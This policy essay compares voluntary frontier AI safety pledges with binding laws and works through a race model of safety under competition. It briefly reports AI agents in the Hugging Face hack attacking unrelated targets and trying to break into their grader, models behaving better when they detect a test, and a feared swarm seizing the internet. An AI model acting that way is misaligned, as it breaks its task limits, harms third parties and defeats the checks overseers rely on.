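# Voluntary AI safety commitments and external regulation: whether either keeps up with AI capabilities

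## The promises and laws that apply to frontier AI companies

In voluntary AI safety commitments, the companies that build the most advanced AI publicly promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in some cases, withhold them if the risk is too high. Governments have collected such promises since July 2023, when seven American companies made the first set at the White House. Legislators moved more slowly, but the European Union, California and New York now have laws that cover some of the same practices. Policymakers, researchers and the companies disagree about whether the promises have any effect, and about whether laws work better or only come later.

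*Frontier developers* are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest examples. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), describes frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The category therefore changes as AI advances, and a model that was in it in 2023 no longer is.

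### What the terms mean

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make or keep. One example is the 2023 promise to "red-team" new models, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Most frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger protections. One threshold might be the ability to help someone with ordinary laboratory training make a biological weapon.

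In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises that if a model reaches the threshold, the company will have certain safeguards in place or stop. In the biological case, it might promise not to release the model unless it can both block requests for help with weapons and secure the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model). People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise. Its weak point is the testing, because the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the model has reached the threshold, and can change the threshold.

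A *binding rule* is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by an authority that can block a release. In California, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a safety framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### The White House commitments, 2023 to 2024

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, went through them one by one. In short, the companies would:

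1. red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders, for misuse, harm to society and national security risks such as biological and cyber attacks;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and develop common standards;
3. guard unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it and run a programme to detect insider threats;
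4. encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for instance by paying bounties;
5. give users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and images, such as a watermark;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its suitable uses and the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

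These promises differ widely in how easily outsiders can check them and how much they require of companies. Anyone can check whether a company pays bounties for bugs, but few outsiders can check how it guards its model weights. The eighth promise comes close to describing what the companies wanted to do anyway. Researchers later scored the signatories on all eight, with uneven results. None of the eight requires a company to withhold a model. A signatory could discover in testing that its model helps with weapons, publish the finding, release the model and still argue that it had kept its promises.

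Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023, which exempted GPT-4 and Claude 2. They last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect. The announcement had no enforcement clause, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a company that broke its public commitments could still face legal consequences if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, chose to act. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the agency act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated broken public promises as deceptive before.

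Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Sixteen companies made the missing promise to hold a model back when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Freshfields thought it significant that both Chinese and American companies took part. The UK government's page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a February 2025 note that further organisations had joined, one of which was Nvidia.

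Each company promised to publish a safety framework that named the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated, and explained how it would stay below them. If no measure could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would neither develop nor deploy the model. The promise covers development because an unreleased model can still do damage if someone steals it or if it acts unexpectedly inside the company's own systems. The companies also promised to follow current best practice on testing, to staff and fund their internal governance, and to be open about how they carried out these commitments. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their thresholds.

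Companies face no penalty for breaking the Seoul promise. Penalties alone would not be enough, because each company sets its own threshold. A company with a high threshold can keep the promise while releasing a model that a stricter signatory would have to withhold. Governments evidently saw this problem, because on the last day of the summit 27 countries and the European Union declared that they wanted to develop shared thresholds in time for the meeting in France.

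### The Joint Commitment, September 2026

The next pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came from Washington after several security incidents. President Donald Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over one of the incidents, a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

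The newer pledge has four points, which Duball summarised for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies will adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it acts as its makers intend. They will give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into technical systems. Outside parties will evaluate them, and an independent committee of each company's board will review internal reports on the controls. All four points concern people and procedures, and none, as Duball reports them, sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. On this count, the newer pledge commits companies to less than the Seoul one.

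Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When asked, in effect, who would deal with problems, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball pointed out that he did not name the FTC, the agency best placed to pursue a company for a broken promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the pledge as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but found that it left other questions unanswered.

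Since early December the Joint Commitment has also had deadlines. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House's AI task force expects companies to have safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Still, the dates make the commitment easier to check, and in two months outsiders should be able to ask each of the six companies whether its review committee exists.

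### The Paris Call, November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The published versions list different signatories and differ slightly in wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but lacks Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which would explain the additions but not Sakana AI's absence. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety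 and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call, Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The declaration's wording is firmer on some measures than on others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use, a concrete promise with no equivalent in the 2023 list or the reported points of the Joint Commitment. They commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. They only "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from openly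 available models, and "recognize" the importance of real-time monitoring and of protection for researchers who raise concerns.

One sentence sounds much stricter because it commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. What this requires depends on the country, and it requires nothing where the authorities have not established or recognised any standards.

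The declaration sets no penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it has no means of enforcement. It also sets no shared risk limits, two and a half years after governments in Seoul set out to agree on some.

### The Dumfries House Principles, December 2026

The most recent and loosest text is a set of ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that convenes policy discussions, published on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the foundation led confidential talks over the autumn. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped to develop the principles.

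Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the headline wording of all ten rules. Several state values: AI drives human progress, it must serve people and the environment, and its benefits and burdens should fall fairly. Two concern work and education. The rules closest to frontier safety are that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The rules also include more specific implications, such as a person's right to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about health or justice.

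It is hard to say what would count as a breach of the Dumfries House Principles, because a company and its critics can disagree indefinitely about what is prudent. Thesis9 found no penalties and no body that checks compliance, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The foundation's announcement lists companies whose people contributed, but no signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

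For the other four pledges the record is clearer. Of the large companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed every one.

| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | yes (joined later) | yes | no |
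| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |

### The binding laws, and what is in dispute

Three laws matter most for frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks or face fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers. The United States has no federal counterpart. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap in the absence of a federal law, with Trump opposed to legislation and Congress at an impasse.

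How far to rely on the promises or the laws depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether competition weakens the promises. A company that holds back a model loses time and customers to rivals that do not, and none of the five pledges compensates it for the loss. The second is whether promises change behaviour at all, since a company may promise only what it already meant to do. The third is whether laws are passed in time. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that the legislative proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, which Congress had not yet passed, had been "rendered obsolete", partly because the technology had advanced.

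## The case for binding rules and the race model behind it

Supporters of binding rules argue that a company loses time and customers if it holds a model back for safety tests and its rivals do not. The company alone bears this loss, and the public gains little from the delay because a rival's model is on the market anyway. If a law makes every frontier developer run the same tests, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped a promise about new releases. It saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

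### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for binding law since June 2026, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under the law he wants, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release or reverse it.

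Amodei would limit that power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Anthropic had not asked for this earlier, and Amodei's explanation is one of the better arguments against early regulation. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then could have forced companies to do pointless work and missed the real risks. Amodei had seen this with Anthropic's own safety framework, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its framework, but amending a statute takes years. Anthropic therefore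 backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that only require disclosure.

Amodei changed his mind because of evidence, above all the hacking ability of an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview. That evidence is about cyberattacks, and Amodei himself says the biological and loss-of-control risks are still to come, so the old objection has weakened less for those two. The proposal seems designed to weaken it further, since the statute would name the four areas and leave the testing itself to evaluators.

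Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which had sharply sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the hack of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

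The plan in the September essay has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of everyone else, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. This fits the incentives of competition, since letting inspectors in puts a company at little disadvantage to its rivals, while training models more slowly could make it lose the lead. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step would need government support for legal reasons, and that coordinated pacing would give companies more time for safety work "without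 sacrificing commercial advantage".

Slowing AI development helps only if someone uses the extra time. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about later dangers. Today's models do show such behaviour. Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability.

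Rivals reacted warmly. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He would let states go further in most areas and keep companies that comply liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed on both points but considered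 Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate", which makes it a poor model for a law.

### Critics who want the government to write the rules

Some supporters of binding law distrust Amodei's version because of who wrote it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and about to sell shares to the public, and that every part of the plan would benefit it. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government put them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such backing. Karpf also asked who would pay them. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company. If they earn a fraction of that, Karpf expects them to apply for a job there eventually.

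Karpf's objection is to voluntary inspection, and Amodei also wants it made compulsory. They differ more over who should design the rule.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for binding rules at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In September, Wheeler (2026) stressed in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI labs must be made to decide in the public interest. After the White House announced the Joint Commitment, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it left the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

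This argument holds even without a race, because a company with no rivals would still have reasons to choose oversight that suits it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar argument in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It says developers should advise on the standards but the government must have the final say, because those who gain from weak oversight should not write the rules. ARI adds that developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year.

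People who agree that a law is needed disagree about what should be in it. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026), also at Brookings, want Congress to act swiftly but look for a path between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. Amodei's blocking power is close to strict approval.

### The demand for a halt

A stricter version of the position holds that no testing regime is enough and that development must stop. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy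 groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include the recursive self-improvement of AI and the development of artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies must stop because nobody can make their AI systems safe at present. According to the complaint, the companies do not fully understand the systems they build and cannot reliably control them. It adds that the systems already break into other people's computers without instruction and will become more capable.

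Much of the plaintiffs' support comes from the defendants' own statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. No court has ruled on any of this. The statements are awkward for the companies in court, but they are opinions about the size of the risk, and some are old (one of Altman's dates from 2015).

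Amodei and the plaintiffs agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether careful developers can make powerful AI safe. Amodei believes they can, and calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The suit has an obvious gap here, because a court order would bind only the defendants, leaving developers in China and American companies that nobody sued free to continue.

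### The race model

Everyone in this debate who appeals to competition assumes that it reduces safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turns this assumption into a small *race model*, a mathematical model of rivals who gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit.

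The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing its place. If the leader's safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − D to overtake it, which would give it a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It holds back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore set s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same result.

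If the lead is D = 0.2 and enmity is e = 0.5, the leader picks s = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the teams hate losing more, so that e = 1, the leader picks only s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the leading teams are tied, so that D = 0, they take no precautions and disaster is certain. A lead of D = 0.5 with e = 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

In the 60% case, neither team wants the outcome. If both added the same amount of safety, they would finish in the same order and both be better off. But the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

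### Adding a legal minimum

The paper's 2013 model has no regulator. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding one. The simple extension below does so and keeps the model's payoffs.

Suppose a law requires every team to have safety of at least f. The second team then cannot overtake a leader whose safety is below f + D. As before, it also does not want to overtake a leader whose safety is at or below D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as the larger of D/e and f + D, again up to 1. With D = 0.2, e = 0.5 and f = 0.7, the leader picks 0.9 and the risk falls from 60% to 10%.

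The leader ends up above the legal minimum because it can now use its whole lead for safety. Enmity also stops affecting the risk. At e = 1, the same minimum cuts the risk from 80% to the same 10%. But a weak law may have no effect. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, any minimum below 0.2 leaves the leader's level of safety unchanged.

The effect of a binding rule depends heavily on which teams it covers. The table compares a few cases for two teams with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5.

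| Rule | Who wins | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Minimum of 0.7 for both | Leader | 0.9 | 10% |
| Minimum of 0.7 for the leader only | Rival | 0.5 | 50% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader only | Rival | 0.3 | 70% |
| Minimum of 0.7 for both, but teams can get away with 0.4 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |

The two cases in which only the leader is bound represent a company that keeps a promise its rival never made, or a national law when the rival is abroad. In both, the leader loses the race. A strict promise still lowers the risk slightly, because the rival can overtake without cutting many corners on safety, but a moderate promise makes the risk higher than it would be with no promise. The model therefore supports the claim that a company which slows down alone falls behind, but it does not show that its restraint is always useless to everyone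 else.

The payoffs also suggest why competitors might ask for regulation together. With a minimum of 0.7 for both teams, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.45. Musk and Altman could therefore welcome Amodei's plan out of self-interest. Karpf's suspicion is also consistent with these payoffs, since the leader gains the most.

### More rivals and more information

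Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens on average, before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. When µ is large, differences in capability decide the race, and teams gain little by cutting corners. When µ is close to 0, a team can win by taking fewer precautions than the others, so the teams take none.

They then compared three states of knowledge. If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team picks the same safety level s. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds risk x in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all cases for n teams. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability c, it picks s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams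 take the most risk. If every team knows every team's capability, safety depends on the lead, as above.

With µ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

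More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. The one exception, outside the table's range, is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

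A surprising result of the race model is that the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge has less reason to take risks, while a leader that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to. Full information, where every team knows every team's position, is safer than private information, where each knows only its own, if there is little enmity between teams and skill matters little. Otherwise, full information tends to be more dangerous.

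This result bears on laws that rely on disclosure. Frontier developers already publish test scores for their models and know roughly where they stand, so they are near the bottom row of the table. In the model, a law that made them reveal more about their capabilities would do no good by itself and might do harm. The result does not extend to disclosure of safety practices, because teams in equilibrium already anticipate how careful their rivals will be. In reality, teams may well think their rivals are more reckless than they are, and disclosure could then make the race less intense. Not knowing rivals' safety practices also matters less under an enforced minimum, because everyone then knows the least careful a rival can be.

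### Does safety cost speed?

The model holds only if c − s is the right score. One objection in *AI arms race* is that an AI system has to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world, so developers have a reason to make it safe even while they race. For example, few customers would buy an agent that deletes their files.

Amodei makes a related argument that counts against binding law. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are compatible with success and competitors copy them. Amodei says that new recruits often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always take more interest in the practice. If safety attracts scarce engineers, it increases a company's capability instead of reducing it. The evidence is one executive's recollection,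 and Amodei also grants that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

Both objections are probably right about some kinds of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it a better product. But binding rules of the kind Amodei proposes mostly concern work that doesn't improve the product, such as waiting two months for an outside laboratory to check whether the model can help build a virus, and withholding the model if it can. The formula c − s applies much better to this kind of work.

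The race model also covers only a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies now release new models every few months and can respond to what a rival did last time. Nobody has measured D, e or µ for the AI industry, and the units are arbitrary, so the 60% and the 10% illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the actual danger.

### Can anyone enforce a minimum?

The extension sets a legal minimum on s, the probability that an AI does not cause a disaster, but no test measures s. A regulator can check whether a company ran certain tests, whether its model refused certain requests and how well it guards its weights, and hope that these correlate with safety. If companies can pass the checks with a true safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.7, the risk in the example is 40% instead of 10%. That is still better than 60%, provided the checks do not use up time that companies would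 have spent on real precautions. Amodei's 95% figure is a reason to worry that the checks can use up that time.

A rival abroad can also ignore American law, which then restrains only the leader, as a unilateral promise would. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. One of those ways is to deny Chinese companies advanced chips. In the model, export controls increase D, and a large enough lead can replace a rule that binds the rival. But the lead has to be very large if each side regards the other's victory as a catastrophe. At e = 1, the leader is completely safe only if D = 1.

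### When trust might be enough

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield questioned the idea that a race is unavoidable. They agreed that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but argued that the problem may be easier to solve than it looks because some races are coordination problems.

Suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush, while a careful company whose rival rushes gets 0. If the rushing company gets 4 in that case, each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, and both will rush unless someone can punish them. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. If the rushing company gets only 2, perhaps because an accident would hurt it too, each company prefers to be careful as long as it expects the other to be. A believable assurance from each that it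 will be careful is then enough to keep both careful without a penalty.

According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from joint caution and stand to lose a lot if both rush. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful when the other is not, and gains little by rushing alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lowering enmity between teams has a similar effect. A leader with a lead of 0.2 becomes completely safe once enmity falls to 0.2, without any regulator. To lower enmity, they suggested that teams build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

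A leading developer has said it expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare. A company could say this in either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both it prefers mutual caution (3) to a mutual rush (1). The two differ only in what the company does after its rival has stopped. Verification would let a company in a coordination problem be careful with confidence, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would show who had cheated without removing the temptation to cheat.

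Even companies that trust each other may need legal permission to hold back products together, because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals and a joint decision like this can look like one of them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from joint safety testing and sharing information, even where this would clearly help. That fear proved reasonable when, nine days after Amodei published the September essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Some of the same companies also face a separate suit for refusing to stop AI development.

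An antitrust exemption would remove this obstacle, and it is a much smaller step than a licensing agency. Whether it would be enough depends on how much a company can gain by rushing while the others wait. That gain has probably grown since 2019. If AI now helps build its successors faster, as Amodei says it does, a lead of a few months can grow by itself, and the payoff for rushing alone rises from 2 towards 4.

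## The case for voluntary commitments before law

Most people who prefer voluntary commitments to statutes expect AI companies to face binding rules eventually, but want legislators to wait until somebody knows what the rules should require. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that democratic governments, not companies on their own, must ultimately set the rules. Supporters of waiting make four main arguments, which depend on different facts and sometimes conflict.

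### Companies know more and can move faster

When seven companies made their promises at the White House in July 2023, the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a Washington think tank, welcomed the choice of "soft law", meaning standards without legal force. It argued that companies and officials can create and refine such standards much faster than legislators can pass statutes. It added that officials who work closely with the people building the technology can oversee it without hindering innovation.

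A company can change its safety framework as soon as its management agrees. If its testers discover in March that a model behaves better when it detects a test, the company can have a new test by April. A legislator might not hear of the problem until the company published it, and would then need a majority in two chambers. The Joint Commitment gives some idea of how quickly voluntary commitments can move. Its deadline for hiring outside auditors, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), falls about 13 weeks after the signing.

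The University of Oxford paper *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* supports the argument from expertise with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia were key to improving safety. But both industries also had regulators that could ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, so their history is better evidence for voluntary initiatives alongside law than before it.

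Expertise also did not prevent the incidents of summer 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) blames badly designed experiments at AI companies for cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, so the failure lay entirely in the companies' procedures for developing and testing them. MacCarthy and Beier call the harm foreseeable. If they are right, the companies knew enough to prevent it but lacked a strong enough reason to do so, which a legal duty could provide. If the companies were surprised, a regulator with less knowledge would probably have missed the danger too.

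Speed is an advantage only if companies use it to strengthen their promises. A company that can tighten a promise in weeks can loosen it just as quickly, and the Seoul commitments let signatories change their approach as long as they publish their reasons. The difference in speed between voluntary commitments and law is also smaller than it looks, because a statute can leave the details to an agency or to authorised evaluators, as Amodei's proposal would, and they can update a test without going back to the legislature.

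If the argument is right, companies should revise their promises faster than legislators revise laws. The dates of companies' safety framework revisions will show whether they do, and their content will show whether revising faster improved safety.

### Early laws can fix the wrong tests in place

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues against hasty rules in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He writes that many bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not fit the models of a few years later. Many state laws also lack a *sunset clause*, which makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it, and make little provision for collecting data on whether they work. A mistaken rule can then stay in force for a long time.

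Frazier gives the example of Utah and Washington, where legislators wanted AI companion companies to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether this helps, and users who see the same banner all day may start to ignore more important warnings. Frazier also cited Amodei, who warned in January 2026 that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology advances quickly.

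The argument also holds that the cost of complying with a law weighs more heavily on small companies. Suppose a law costs every company $5 million a year in lawyers, auditors and paperwork. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The law would protect the larger company from the smaller one even if nobody intended it to. California and New York tried to avoid this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Frazier, startups dispute that the exemption spares them the extra burden, but the essay gives no figures for what they pay.

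The strength of the argument depends on the law. The companion bills prescribe an exact procedure, which a legislature can easily get wrong. California's law on frontier models requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, so it cannot lock in a bad test in the same way. The argument applies more strongly to Amodei's later proposal, because the government would block releases based on tests that are still immature.

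Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, warned in the Washington Examiner that if the Trump administration gives up its light-touch approach to regulation now, it will probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. In Londoño's view, a government that responds to every advance with panic and heavier regulation does not have much of a policy. This is a fair criticism of improvised rules. But safety frameworks are also designed to require heavier protection as models become more capable, and they count as policy because the company sets the thresholds in advance, as a legislature could too.

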